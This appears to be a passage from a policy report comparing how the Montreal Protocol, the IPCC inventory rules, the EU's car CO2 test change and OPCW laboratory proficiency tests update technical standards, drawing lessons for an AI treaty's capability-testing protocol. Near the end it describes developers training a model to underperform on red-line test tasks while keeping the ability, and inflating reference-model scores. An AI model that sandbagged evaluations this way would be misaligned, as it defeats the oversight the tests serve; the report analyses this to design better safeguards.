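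TEAP presented its findings to the delegates in person and recommended a faster phase-out. One leader of its task force admitted that the group had not addressed the cost-effectiveness of the alternatives. Kuwait called an acceleration unrealistic, citing urban growth in Asia and a lack of substitutes, while the European Community said that substitutes existed for most uses. TEAP's formal role is to answer the parties' questions, and it does not propose or vote on adjustments.

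A closed group of delegates negotiated from Tuesday to Friday, mostly about money and the baseline for measuring the cuts. The United States wanted to use consumption in 2008 and 2009, while many developing countries preferred 2009 and 2010 or later. On Friday evening the delegates settled on 2009 and 2010, and developing countries accepted larger cuts in return. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6* contains the resulting schedule for both production and consumption.

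| From | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 75 percent below baseline | no limit yet |
| 2013 | unchanged | freeze at the 2009–2010 average |
| 2015 | 90 percent below baseline | 10 percent below baseline |
| 2020 | zero, except 0.5 percent until 2030 | 35 percent below baseline |
| 2025 | unchanged | 67.5 percent below baseline |
| 2030 | zero | zero, except an average of 2.5 percent a year until 2040 |

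The exceptions were for servicing existing refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment. The decision also promised developing countries "stable and sufficient" money from the Multilateral Fund, which pays their extra costs of complying with the protocol. Argentina and Brazil had wanted a legal link between the funding and the cuts, but the binding text of the adjustment, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 2007 in Montreal* (2007), doesn't mention the fund.

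At the same meeting, the parties asked TEAP to study HCFC alternatives for air conditioning in developing countries, including in difficult climates. They had thus set binding dates before they had all the technical answers. This risk was acceptable because the developing countries' freeze was more than five years away and a later adjustment could correct mistakes.

EFCTC (2007), an industry body, expected the adjustment to take effect before June 2008. If the proposals arrived just before the six-month deadline, the process took about 14 months. Adjustments tend to take effect more than six months after adoption, because the six-month period starts with the depositary's notice. The first adjustments, agreed in London on 29 June 1990, took effect on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The adjustments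 of November 1992 took almost ten months.

Adjustments can also loosen the rules. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*, in force since June 2019, let countries use small amounts of HCFCs for making rocket engines, servicing fire-protection equipment and treating burns. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists seven rounds of adjustments, five between 1990 and 1999 and the others in 2007 and 2018.

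### Whether the parties have ever voted

In 2007 all 191 parties agreed to an adjustment by consensus, according to *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*. It is unclear whether they have ever voted on one. The 1995 text states only that the meeting "decides", which could mean by vote or by consensus. The parties have postponed a disagreement at least once, in 2005, when they deferred a European Community proposal to change the methyl bromide schedule for developing countries.

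A voting rule can affect negotiations even if nobody uses it. In 2007, a single reluctant government had little to gain by holding out alone, because it knew the others could outvote it. Developing countries as a group had more leverage, because no vote could pass without a majority of them. That may help explain why they obtained a later baseline and a promise of funding.

### What the Kigali Amendment added

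HFCs came into wide use as replacements for CFCs and HCFCs. They don't destroy ozone, so the old formula would have put a country's calculated consumption of them at zero, but they do trap heat, many of them hundreds or thousands of times more strongly than carbon dioxide. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer* (2019), which contains the Kigali text, therefore uses a different coefficient, global warming potential, which compares the warming from a kilogram of a gas with that from a kilogram of carbon dioxide. A party multiplies its tonnes of each HFC by this number, and the total, in carbon dioxide equivalents, counts against its limit. For most developed countries, the limit fell to 90 percent of the baseline in 2019 and 60 percent in 2024, and it will reach 15 percent in 2036.

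The amendment also allowed the parties to adjust global warming potentials. A revision could matter a good deal because all HFCs count towards one total, as substances A and B did in the invented example. The parties can adjust the potentials of HCFCs too, because each developed country's HFC baseline includes part of its old HCFC allowance. Judging by the Secretariat's list, the parties have not used this power so far. The only later round of adjustments listed is the one that loosened the HCFC rules.

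Governments needed ratification to introduce the new coefficient, but they can now revise its values without it. The ratified text of an AI treaty could likewise set the kind of measurement for each red line and let the parties adjust the numbers.

### Coefficients and new substances in an AI testing protocol

In 2007 the parties had already agreed to end the use of HCFCs, but they disagreed about how fast and who would pay. They knew exactly which chemicals the agreement covered, and substitutes existed for most uses. The Ozone Secretariat cites the existence of substitutes as one reason the protocol also suited HFCs. A company that gives up an HCFC can still sell refrigerators. A company that had to give up an AI model because the model could break into networks might lose its best general-purpose product, unless it could remove only that ability. Governments would probably be much less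 willing to let other parties outvote them on such a loss.

Some parts of a testing protocol resemble an adjustable coefficient, such as the number of attempts a model gets at each task, the computing time testers allow it, and the score that counts as crossing a red line. A panel could rerun the tests to measure the effect of changing the number of attempts or the computing time, and the parties could then adjust either by majority. The red-line score resembles the amounts in a phase-out schedule, which the parties negotiate using a panel's findings.

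The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that no single bridging factor could convert results between an old test and a new one, although such a factor looks even more like an ozone-depleting potential. The settings that roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score could not have done the same for GPT-6 Astra, which already scored over 60 percent on the standard harness. A single ozone-depleting potential works for methyl bromide because a tonne of it does much the same damage whichever country releases it. Each AI model would need its own factor, and testers could find it only by running the model under the new harness, which would make the conversion unnecessary.

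Adding a red line would be like adding a substance to the Montreal Protocol. If a treaty covered attacks on computer networks, parties that wanted it to cover large-scale political persuasion as well would be asking the others to limit something they had never agreed to limit. Ratification seems appropriate for such an addition, although the Kigali experience suggests it could take ten years.

A new harness or set of tasks is harder to classify. On paper, it resembles a new coefficient because it only changes how the parties measure an ability they have already agreed to limit, but its effect could be closer to that of a new ban. In the ozone example, the limit rose with the coefficient because the baseline uses the same formula. A fixed test threshold would stay the same when testers switched to a stronger harness, so a model that had been legal could suddenly become illegal. The parties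 could raise the threshold each time to compensate, but then a model with the same dangerous ability might stay legal however well testers learned to measure it.

An AI treaty could copy the ozone treaty's lighter route for destruction technologies by referring to harnesses "approved by the Parties" and letting each meeting add to the list. Governments accept that route in the ozone treaty because each newly approved technology gives them another way to reduce the production that counts against them. A stronger harness would usually raise the scores that count against a state's companies, so the governments most affected would probably insist on a procedure that let them slow its adoption.

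## IPCC inventory guidelines, adopted by decisions of the climate treaty's parties

The parties to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty on global warming, rely on a manual written by another organisation, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol write coefficients into their own treaty. The UNFCCC parties decide which edition of the manual binds them and from what date, and no state has to ratify the decision. But they have never agreed on a voting rule, so each decision needs consensus.

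The IPCC guidelines explain how to compile an inventory, a country's yearly account of the greenhouse gases it emits and removes from the air. Governments mostly calculate these amounts because they cannot measure them directly. In the simplest method, they multiply an activity, such as keeping cattle, by an emission factor, such as the methane one animal releases in a year. They then convert the result into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, using the gas's global warming potential. Emission factors and warming potentials come from research and change as it improves.

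### Who writes the manual and who makes it binding

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has 195 member countries, reviews published research on the climate. Its inventory task force oversees the inventory guidelines, and outside experts write them. More than 280 scientists and experts worked on the latest update, according to the IPCC (2019). For the next update, the IPCC (2025) requires authors to consider all the literature up to a cut-off date and to write step-by-step instructions. They must also disclose their financial interests, since many inventory specialists work for governments or industry. Governments and outside experts review the drafts, and authors must explain why they reject a comment.

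Governments approve the outline of the IPCC guidelines before writing starts and accept the finished report, but it is still not binding. The climate convention calls for "comparable methodologies to be agreed upon by the Conference of the Parties", the treaty's annual meeting, as the IPCC (2019) notes in its foreword to the latest update. The parties to the 2015 Paris Agreement have a similar meeting.

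### The years from publication to mandatory use

The IPCC approved a revised edition of the guidelines in 1996, and the convention's parties agreed to use it at their meeting in Kyoto in December 1997. The next edition, finished in 2006, took much longer to become binding. In May 2010 governments met in Bonn for the first of two workshops on revising their reporting rules (UNFCCC, 2010). The parties adopted rules based on the 2006 edition in Durban in 2011 and revised them in Warsaw in 2013.

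The Warsaw decision, 24/CP.19, made the 2006 guidelines mandatory for developed countries' inventories from April 2015, nine years after the IPCC finished them. Part of the remaining delay was practical. The deadline depended on new reporting software, and countries could submit late if the software was late (UNFCCC, *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its nineteenth session*, 2014).

Developing countries had even longer to start using the 2006 edition. Decision 18/CMA.1 of December 2018, published as UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support*, requires every party to the Paris Agreement to use it. The first reports were due by the end of 2024, 18 years after that edition was published, although the least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion.

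The IPCC accepted an update, the 2019 Refinement, in May 2019. It corrects and adds to the 2006 guidelines without replacing them, so anyone compiling an inventory needs both documents. The GHG Management Institute, which trains emissions accountants, regretted this in *Should I use the new IPCC GHG Inventory Guidelines?* and explained that replacing the 2006 edition was politically unacceptable. The parties do not appear to have made the Refinement mandatory in the more than seven years since. Countries can still use it, because the Paris rules allow national methods that are consistent with the 2006 guidelines if the country explains them.

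### Fixed and moving references

The Paris rules name the 2006 edition of the IPCC guidelines and any later version "agreed upon by" the parties, which makes the reference fixed. If the rules had required "the current IPCC guidelines", a moving reference, the 2019 Refinement would have bound every party as soon as the panel accepted it. The parties took the same approach to warming potentials, requiring countries to use the values from the IPCC's fifth assessment report, published in 2013 and 2014, or later values that the parties agree on.

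The IPCC and the climate treaty have nearly the same member governments, so the parties had little reason to fear that outsiders would set their duties, as they might have feared with the nuclear suppliers' list. They probably had more practical reasons for citing a fixed edition of the guidelines. IPCC delegates discuss whether a method is sound, but they don't settle when a country with few statisticians must start using it or who will pay. A new method also changes the emissions totals on which each government's promises are based. And if all countries change editions on a known date, their inventories stay comparable.

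The drawback is that a few governments can keep an old edition in force by withholding consent. Once the parties agree, however, the change can be quick to draft. In one decision under the Kyoto Protocol, the UNFCCC parties updated many earlier decisions at once by providing that mentions of older guidance "shall be read as references to" the 2006 guidelines.

### Recalculation

If a government applied a new method only to the current year, its reported emissions might rise or fall solely because the method changed. Paris Agreement parties must therefore recalculate earlier years with the new method. Most must report every year since 1990 and explain each recalculation. Developing countries that need flexibility may report only the reference year of their climate pledge and the years from 2020. Where old records are missing, compilers estimate the missing values, for example by interpolating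 between years with data.

An invented country had 8 million cattle in its base year and has 6.4 million now. Each animal is estimated to release 100 kilograms of methane a year, and methane has a warming potential of 25, so each counts as 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide. New research then raises the estimate to 125 kilograms. The figures below are in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

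| | Old factor | New factor in both years | New factor in the current year only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base year: energy + cattle | 80 + 20 = 100 | 80 + 25 = 105 | 80 + 20 = 100 |
| Current year: energy + cattle | 60 + 16 = 76 | 60 + 20 = 80 | 60 + 20 = 80 |
| Cut since the base year | 24 percent | 23.8 percent | 20 percent |

Recalculation barely changes the percentage cut but raises the current total by four million tonnes. A government that had promised to stay below 78 million tonnes would now be in breach, even though its herd had not grown. The percentage changes more when emissions from the revised source have followed a different trend from the rest. If the herd had grown to 9.6 million, for example, the new factor would have reduced the cut from 16 percent to 14.3 percent.

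### Frozen baselines under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave most developed countries an emissions budget for a first commitment period, from 2008 to 2012. The budget was a percentage of the country's base-year emissions, usually those of 1990, multiplied by five. A country with base-year emissions of 100 million tonnes and a limit of 92 percent had a budget of 460 million tonnes. Once expert reviewers had checked this figure, it stayed the same for the whole period, even if the government later recalculated its base-year emissions.

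Article 5 of the protocol similarly limited revisions to methods and warming potentials, which could affect only the targets for commitment periods that the parties adopted after the revision. The first targets used a warming potential of 21 for methane. The IPCC raised the value to 23 in 2001 and to 25 in 2007, but countries kept using 21 until the end of 2012 and switched to 25 for the second commitment period.

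The freeze could not prevent every mismatch between budgets and reported emissions. If a government corrected one of its own emission factors in 2010, its reported emissions changed but its budget did not. The Paris Agreement has no common budget to freeze, because each country sets its own pledge. A country that recalculates its inventory also updates the baseline for its pledge where appropriate, and other governments can read its explanation.

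### Disputes over the next methodology reports

In January 2024 the IPCC decided to produce new guidance by the end of 2027 on technologies that capture carbon dioxide or remove it from the air. Experts proposed an outline that included a volume on removing the gas from oceans and other waters. Governments could not agree on it in early 2025, and the dispute continued in Lima that October.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025) reports that Palau, Belgium, France, Switzerland, Austria, Germany, and Antigua and Barbuda opposed the volume. They doubted that the technologies were effective, scalable and legal, and worried about environmental harm. Saudi Arabia wanted the guidance to cover every technology the experts had recognised. The panel removed the volume and promised an expert meeting on the subject, but kept a narrow chapter on capturing carbon dioxide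 from water that inland and coastal plants already process.

Belgium said afterwards that including carbon removal at sea would have sent the wrong signal. The volume would only have explained how to count such removals, but a counting rule makes it easier for a country to claim credit for them, so governments argued as if the panel were endorsing the technology. An AI protocol could meet resistance for the opposite reason, because governments might oppose a test for an ability they don't want restricted.

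The IPCC is also writing guidance on short-lived climate forcers, pollutants such as soot that affect the climate for a relatively short time. According to Pluboard's *IPCC experts meet in Rome to advance 2027 climate emissions report* (2026), the draft is scheduled for review from 31 August to 25 October 2026 and for adoption in 2027.

A wider dispute over when to publish the IPCC's seventh assessment of climate science could harm both reports. Templeton and Wilkins (2026) report in *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* that friction over the timetable spread to other business in Bangkok in March, while the panel was spending more than its members contributed. The next session, in Addis Ababa in October, ended without a timetable or a budget, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026).

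Several governments, including India, Saudi Arabia and Russia, want two of the three main assessment reports to come out in 2029, after the parties review their collective progress in 2028. They argue that a faster schedule would exclude scientists from poorer countries. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, says in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". Opponents fear that the 2028 review would lack the latest science. The dispute isn't about the methodology reports, but the same fund pays for both kinds of report. A delay could also hold back new warming potentials, which come from the assessment reports.

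The IPCC has no legal power, but it still draws political criticism. At the UN climate conference in November 2026, a Saudi delegate speaking for the Arab Group accused the panel of dismissing carbon capture as greenwashing and asked whether it was greenwashing itself, according to ABC Color's *Arabia Saudí cuestiona al grupo de expertos climáticos* (2026).

The parties must first review the Paris reporting rules by 2028. An earlier UNFCCC draft would have required further reviews every five years unless the parties decided otherwise. In the final version, later reviews happen only when the parties consider them appropriate, so they are not required to take up a new edition of the IPCC guidelines.

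### What an AI treaty could copy

An AI treaty could likewise have specialists in elicitation write and publish each edition of the testing protocol, and let governments decide when it became mandatory. Laboratories could try a new edition while the old one was still binding, much as the climate parties encourage countries to use a 2013 supplement on wetlands without requiring it. If testers reported results under both editions, governments would see the effect of a change before voting on it.

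Naming the edition would also tell developers exactly which test applies. But the treaty would need a deadline for deciding on each new edition, or the testing protocol could stay unchanged for years, as the inventory rules did. Tacit acceptance would be one way to set one.

The climate rules also let countries replace a default emission factor with a more accurate national one, and an AI treaty could likewise let testers use a harness other than the default. Developers would be tempted to choose whichever harness gave the lower score, so the annex could allow an alternative only if it produced a higher score than the default.

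Freezing a testing protocol for a period, as Kyoto froze its warming potentials, would protect developers from rule changes in the middle of a project. But a freeze would be riskier for AI than it was for methane. Countries that used a warming potential of 21 for methane instead of 25 all understated their methane emissions by about a sixth. A testing protocol that omitted a setting able to triple a score, as OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, could miss a forbidden model altogether. The freeze would have to be short, perhaps a year, with an exception for urgent discoveries.

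### Why past AI results cannot simply be recalculated

A statistician needs only old herd counts and a new factor to recalculate the invented country's emissions. A model's old test records are less useful. Testers can rescore the saved transcripts if only the scoring changes, but if the harness changes, they have to run the model again, because the transcripts cannot show what it would have done with better tools or a longer memory. They need the same version of the model, which its developer may have deleted. Estimating the missing result from neighbouring models, as compilers do for missing years, would be a poor basis for banning a particular model. European regulators could not rely on old records either when they changed the laboratory test for cars, so they had to find a way to convert between the two tests.

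A red line also has no base year to offset part of the effect of a stronger harness. Negotiators could create a rough equivalent by setting the threshold relative to a reference model that testers rerun under each new edition. If the new harness helped both models equally, their relative position would not change. But the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that models gain by different amounts. More seriously, if better elicitation showed that both models could break into a well-defended network, the newer one might still pass because its lead over the older one had not grown.

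## The replacement of the NEDC car emissions test by the WLTP

The European Union (EU) had measured carbon dioxide (CO2) from new cars with the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) since the 1990s. Between 2017 and 2020 it moved to the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which gives the same car a CO2 figure about a fifth higher. The legal limits were in NEDC grams per kilometre, so regulators had to convert them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, soon reported evidence that carmakers were inflating the figures used for the conversion.

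### How carmakers optimised for the old test

In both tests, a car drives on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed schedule of speeds, while instruments analyse its exhaust. The rollers imitate the drag of air and tyres on a road. Manufacturers measure that drag beforehand, usually by letting a car coast down from high speed on a test track. Testing in a laboratory makes results repeatable, so regulators can compare one car with another.

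The NEDC dates from the 1970s, according to *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles*, a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (Suarez, Komnos and colleagues, 2023). Regulators last amended it in the 1990s. *New WLTP emissions regulations* (CompleteCar.ie, 2017) compares the two tests, and *On the Way to "Real-World" CO2 Values* (Dornoff, Tietge and Mock, 2020) explains the battery rule in the last row.

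| | NEDC | WLTP |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Distance | 11 km | 23.25 km |
| Average speed | 34 km/h | 46.5 km/h |
| Top speed | 120 km/h | 131 km/h |
| Gear changes | at fixed points | at points that vary by car |
| Optional equipment | ignored | counted |
| Charging the battery before the test | allowed | forbidden |

The NEDC rules allowed carmakers to report lower emissions without saving drivers any fuel. Carmakers could start the test with a full battery, so the engine did not have to recharge it. They could measure drag under ideal conditions and test the car at an unrealistically low weight. They could also give one car's result to similar cars that emitted up to 4 percent more.

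### The gap between the laboratory and the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that supports stricter vehicle standards, tracked the gap between official and real-world fuel use for years. The 2018 edition of its series, *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), used fuel records for about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries. Fuel use is a good substitute for a CO2 measurement because nearly all the carbon in fuel leaves the engine as CO2. The records came from sources such as company fuel cards, magazines' test drives and Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers log each visit to the pump. The researchers calculated the difference between each car's real and official figures as a percentage of the official one, then averaged the results, giving private and company cars equal weight.

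The gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions grew from about 8 percent for cars of 2001 to 39 percent for those of 2017. Earlier editions differ slightly. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2016) put the gap at 9 percent in 2001 and 42 percent in 2015, but all the editions agree on roughly 40 percent by the middle of the decade. Between 2001 and 2017 the average official figure for new cars fell from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, or 30 percent. Adding the gap to both figures gives about 184 and 165 grams, a fall of 10 percent, so nearly two thirds of the official reduction did not occur on the road.

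Spritmonitor's results match those of the German Mobility Panel, a survey that aims to represent the whole population, although drivers who log their fuel may not be typical. A constant bias also couldn't make the gap grow over time. The size of the gap is less certain, because it depends on how people drive. When the Spanish magazine km77 lowered the top speed of its test drives, the gap shrank by 18 percentage points for 20 cars that it tested at both top speeds.

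Tietge and colleagues cite one study that attributes more than a third of the gap to manufacturers' drag measurements and another that attributes more than half to tolerances in the laboratory test. The timing also suggests that carmakers were exploiting the test. The gap jumped when manufacturers launched redesigned models, and it grew especially fast between 2009 and 2015, when the EU's first mandatory CO2 limits were taking effect. It then levelled off, by which time carmakers had already met their 2015 target and may have run out of ways to exploit the test.

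### From a UN forum to EU law

The new test came from the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), which manages two main agreements on vehicle rules. Under the 1958 agreement, countries that apply a UN Regulation recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer needs only one. Amendments take effect by tacit acceptance unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months. The 1998 agreement also includes countries that stayed out of the older one, such as the United States and China. It produces global technical regulations, which need consensus. A country that votes for one must put it through its own rule-making process, but need not adopt it or recognise other countries' approvals.

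In 2007 a UN subcommittee decided to develop a test that would reflect real driving better and work in many markets. According to *EU countries implement new procedure improving measurement of vehicle fuel consumption*, by the European car suppliers' association CLEPA, the test's designers used data from around the world. WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted the first version in 2014 as Global Technical Regulation No. 15 under the 1998 agreement, and also planned a UN Regulation on it.

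The EU and a few neighbouring countries were the first to make the WLTP legally binding. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1151* (2017), which called the information from the NEDC "no longer adequate", brought the test into EU law on 27 July 2017. The EU wrote its own regulation, which fills 643 pages of the Official Journal, and set its own dates, although it could have referred to the UN text and accepted its future versions automatically.

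*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1153* (2017) lists the dates when the WLTP became mandatory for cars. New types had to pass it from 1 September 2017, and all newly registered cars from 1 September 2018. Manufacturers and dealers could still sell leftover cars from discontinued series for another year, so the last NEDC-approved cars left the market by 1 September 2019. Larger vans had an extra year at each stage. The new test first became binding ten years after the decision to write it.

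### Converting between the two tests

The EU limits each manufacturer's average emissions across all the new cars it sells in a year. For 2020 the target for the whole market was 95 grams on the NEDC. Manufacturers with heavier cars got a higher limit, according to this formula:

target = 95 + 0.0333 × (average mass in kilograms − 1,379.88)

A manufacturer whose cars averaged 1,500 kilograms could emit an average of 99 grams of CO2 per kilometre. If it exceeded this limit, it had to pay €95 per excess gram for every car it sold that year.

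Cars approved from September 2017 had WLTP results, but CO2 limits were still based on the NEDC until the end of 2020, so regulators also needed an NEDC figure for each of these cars. Running both tests on every model would have doubled the work and let manufacturers tune a car for one test and not the other, so the Commission provided a simulation program, CO2MPAS, to estimate the NEDC figures. Researchers built it using results from 20 cars put through both tests and about 8,000 simulated tests based on those results. They then checked and adjusted it with another 48 cars. CO2MPAS did not cover hybrids, so manufacturers still had to run both tests on them.

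For each family of similar cars, the manufacturer declared a WLTP figure and an NEDC figure for the version that needed the most energy to drive the cycle, and could also declare figures for the version that needed the least. An outside testing service ran the WLTP on cars the manufacturer supplied. CO2MPAS then adjusted a model of the car until it matched the measured emissions in each of the test's four phases, and ran the model through the NEDC. If the simulated result was no more than 4 percent above the declared NEDC figure, the declared figure stood. Otherwise, the manufacturer could accept the simulated result or ask for a physical test. If the manufacturer had declared figures for both versions, the other cars in the family got values in between, according to the energy they needed.

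The program also picked about one family in ten at random for a physical NEDC test. If any result was more than 4 percent above the declared figure, or if the manufacturer had supplied faulty data, regulators raised the average for its whole fleet.

Some settings in CO2MPAS were political choices. The Commission and the member states decided that the program should assume a fully charged battery, because the NEDC had allowed one. This gave manufacturers full credit for a trick that the WLTP had banned. To keep the limit equally strict, the EU had to convert results to the NEDC as carmakers had learned to use it, including its loopholes.

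From 2021 the limits were in WLTP grams. The EU multiplied each manufacturer's 2020 limit by a bridging factor, the ratio of the manufacturer's average declared WLTP figure to its average declared NEDC figure in 2020, and then adjusted the result for changes in the weight of its cars. Among 3.8 million cars registered in 2018, Dornoff and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.21, with 1.19 for petrol cars and 1.24 for diesels. A single factor would have been simpler but unfair, because the averages for individual manufacturers ranged from 1.15 to 1.24.

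### Inflated figures in the reference year

Carmakers normally want low CO2 figures, so the WLTP rules stopped them from declaring less than the test had measured but did not cap the figure they could declare. In 2020, however, a high WLTP figure raised a manufacturer's limits for 2021 to 2024 and did it little harm that year, because the 2020 limit was still in NEDC grams. A low NEDC figure made the 2020 limit easier to meet and increased the bridging factor.

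A hypothetical manufacturer makes cars of average weight, so its 2020 limit is 95 grams of CO2 per kilometre. Its cars emit 95 grams on the NEDC and 110 on the WLTP, and the cars stay the same in 2021.

| | Accurate figures | WLTP declared 5 percent too high | WLTP too high and NEDC too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared NEDC, 2020 | 95 | 95 | 92 |
| Declared WLTP, 2020 | 110 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| Bridging factor | 1.158 | 1.216 | 1.255 |
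| WLTP limit, 2021 | 110 | 115.5 | 119.3 |
| Real WLTP emissions, 2021 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Unused allowance | 0 | 5.5 | 9.3 |

At €95 per gram, an allowance of 5.5 grams could save the manufacturer up to €520 per car in penalties. The understated NEDC figure in the last column carried almost no risk for the manufacturer, because it could differ from the CO2MPAS result by up to 4 percent, and a larger difference led only to a physical test. The tolerance allowed for errors in the simulation, but it also applied to physical tests, whose results usually vary by about 1 percent.

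The Commission warned EU lawmakers about this incentive in July 2018. It had found that manufacturers' declared WLTP figures were on average 4.5 percent above the measured ones, and up to 13 percent for some models. In a few cases it also found suspicious test settings. *Fake emissions tests cheat consumers and the environment* (2018), by the British government's climate advisers, the Climate Change Committee, lists depleted batteries, disabled stop-start systems and inefficient gears. There was less evidence for such settings than for high declarations. Dornoff and colleagues mention detailed data on two cars whose WLTP results had risen by about 5 percent, and on a third with different gear changes in the two tests. *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets* (Müller, 2018) reports that manufacturers denied any trickery.

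The Commission could change the testing rules itself, and did so within five months. From December 2018, manufacturers had to use the same gear-change strategy in both tests, switch on every fuel-saving device and report their measured results. However, the formula for the 2021–2024 limits was already law and did not change. For the limits from 2025, a 2019 regulation replaced the declared WLTP figures with the measured ones.

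Suarez and colleagues later calculated that in 2020 manufacturers' declared WLTP figures were on average 4.8 percent above the measured ones. The Commission's warning had therefore not reduced the difference. Some of it was probably innocent, because declaring a slightly high figure makes a manufacturer less likely to fail later checks on cars from its production line. On average, the declared figures were 1.211 times the NEDC figures, and the measured ones were 1.157 times. Multiplying the 95-gram target by each ratio gives results about five grams per kilometre apart.

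The correction removed only part of the incentive, because the new baseline still uses declared NEDC figures. In the invented example, measured WLTP figures would bring the second manufacturer's starting point back to 110 grams, but the third's would still be 113.6. Since 2025, however, the baseline has been a market-wide average of 110.1 grams, so a single manufacturer no longer keeps the full benefit of its own figures. The limit is 15 percent below that baseline for 2025 to 2029, at 93.6 grams, and 55 percent below it for 2030 to 2034. Any remaining error in the 2020 conversion will therefore affect car limits for more than a decade.

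### Fuel meters as a check on the test

The WLTP at first narrowed the gap between official and real emissions, but the gap then began to widen again. According to Clean Energy Wire (2024), the ICCT found a gap of 8 percent for 2018 and 14 percent for 2022. Official emissions fell by 7.3 percent over those years, while emissions on the road fell by 2.3 percent. The 2018 figure is uncertain, since Dornoff and colleagues had estimated about 14 percent for that year from only 526 cars.

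New cars in the EU now carry meters that record fuel use, so the EU no longer has to rely on volunteers to track the gap between test results and real-world fuel use. The European Commission has been collecting the meter data for cars first registered from 2021, and ICCT has analysed the records of about eight million of them. National authorities must also check cars in use for strategies that artificially improve their test results. If they find one, the Commission takes it into account when it calculates the manufacturer's average emissions. The meter data does not yet affect these averages, but in 2027 the Commission must assess whether it could adjust them to real-world fuel use from 2030.

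### Optimisation and conversion in AI tests

A test for an AI red line may work well now but fail once a treaty gives it legal force. The gap between car emissions in the NEDC and on the road grew fastest when carmakers faced mandatory limits. AI developers now want high scores on most benchmarks because high scores sell models, but under a treaty they would want low scores on the red-line test. They could train a model to do badly on tasks like those in the protocol while it kept the ability in other settings. Even if a test works well today, negotiators could therefore learn little from that about how well it would work under a treaty. Keeping the tasks secret would make such training harder, but it would also stop developers from checking their own models before an official test.

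The WLTP gave higher CO2 figures than the NEDC for the same cars, so the EU raised its limits to keep them about as strict as before. This was reasonable for CO2, because the harm does not jump at 95 grams per kilometre and the aim was to reduce emissions steadily. Raising the threshold for a dangerous AI capability in the same way would be much riskier.

If negotiators set the threshold relative to a reference model, developers would have the same incentive as carmakers in 2020 to inflate the reference score. They might tune the reference model's prompts carefully and test their newer models with plain ones. Carmakers knew years in advance that 2020 would be the reference year. An AI treaty could avoid giving such notice by choosing an older model that inspectors already had a copy of. The same outside testers could then put equal effort into eliciting the capabilities of both models. A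 common threshold for all companies would also reduce what any one of them gained from an inflated reference score.

Checking an AI test against real use would be harder than reading fuel meters. Every car burns fuel on every trip, so an average over millions of cars reveals the gap between test and road. Most users of an AI model never try to break into a computer network, so an average of their results would not show whether the test had underestimated the model's ability to do so. Inspectors would have to look for the rare cases in which someone got more out of a model than the official testers had. Those most likely to do this with harmful intent would also be the most likely to run the model on their own computers, where neither the developer nor an inspector could see the results.

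## The OPCW's designated laboratories and their proficiency tests

A common testing protocol gives common results only if the people using it are about equally skilled. The OPCW checks this by regularly sending laboratories samples whose contents the organisers already know. In the round from October 2024 to March 2025, the organisers added eight chemicals to the samples. OPCW (2025) reports that seven of the 24 regular participants identified all eight with good enough data, and one sent no report in time. The other 16 missed the same substance, N,N-diisopropylethanimidamide, and five of them made no other mistake. If inspectors had sent any of the 16 a sample containing only that compound, the laboratory would probably have reported nothing.

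Elicitation probably depends on skill even more than chemical analysis does. A protocol can set the number of attempts a model gets, but it cannot ensure that a tester notices when the model is failing because it loses its reasoning between steps. So two evaluators could follow an AI treaty's annex exactly and still reach different conclusions about the same model.

### How a laboratory earns its designation

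Only designated laboratories may analyse the samples that OPCW inspectors send out, and any laboratory in a member state can apply for designation. Under the conditions in OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory needs a quality system that meets ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and accreditation from an outside body for work on chemical warfare agents. It must have entered at least three of the last five proficiency tests, and its last three grades must be three As, or two As and a B. OPCW was already applying the grade rule in 1998.

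A laboratory gets an A for identifying every added chemical, a B for all but one, a C for more than half and a D for fewer than half. An identification counts only if the laboratory's data prove it. In the round that ended in March 2026, Hungary's military laboratory reported all seven added chemicals but received a D because its data supported none of them.

A laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't in the sample gets an F. Under the OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2015), it also loses its designation, while a laboratory that misses most of the chemicals is suspended until its grades recover. The stricter penalty for false positives makes sense because one could lead governments to accuse a state of a chemical attack that never happened.

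Designated laboratories must prove their competence again every calendar year. This burdened the laboratories doing most of the real casework, so the member states made an exception in OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015). A laboratory can receive an A for the next test without taking it if it has analysed real samples well, the work was at least as demanding as a test, and it correctly identified the chemicals in control samples that the OPCW sent with the real ones. This probably explains why Belgian, French and German laboratories have an A for the latest environmental test although none of them is in its table of participants.

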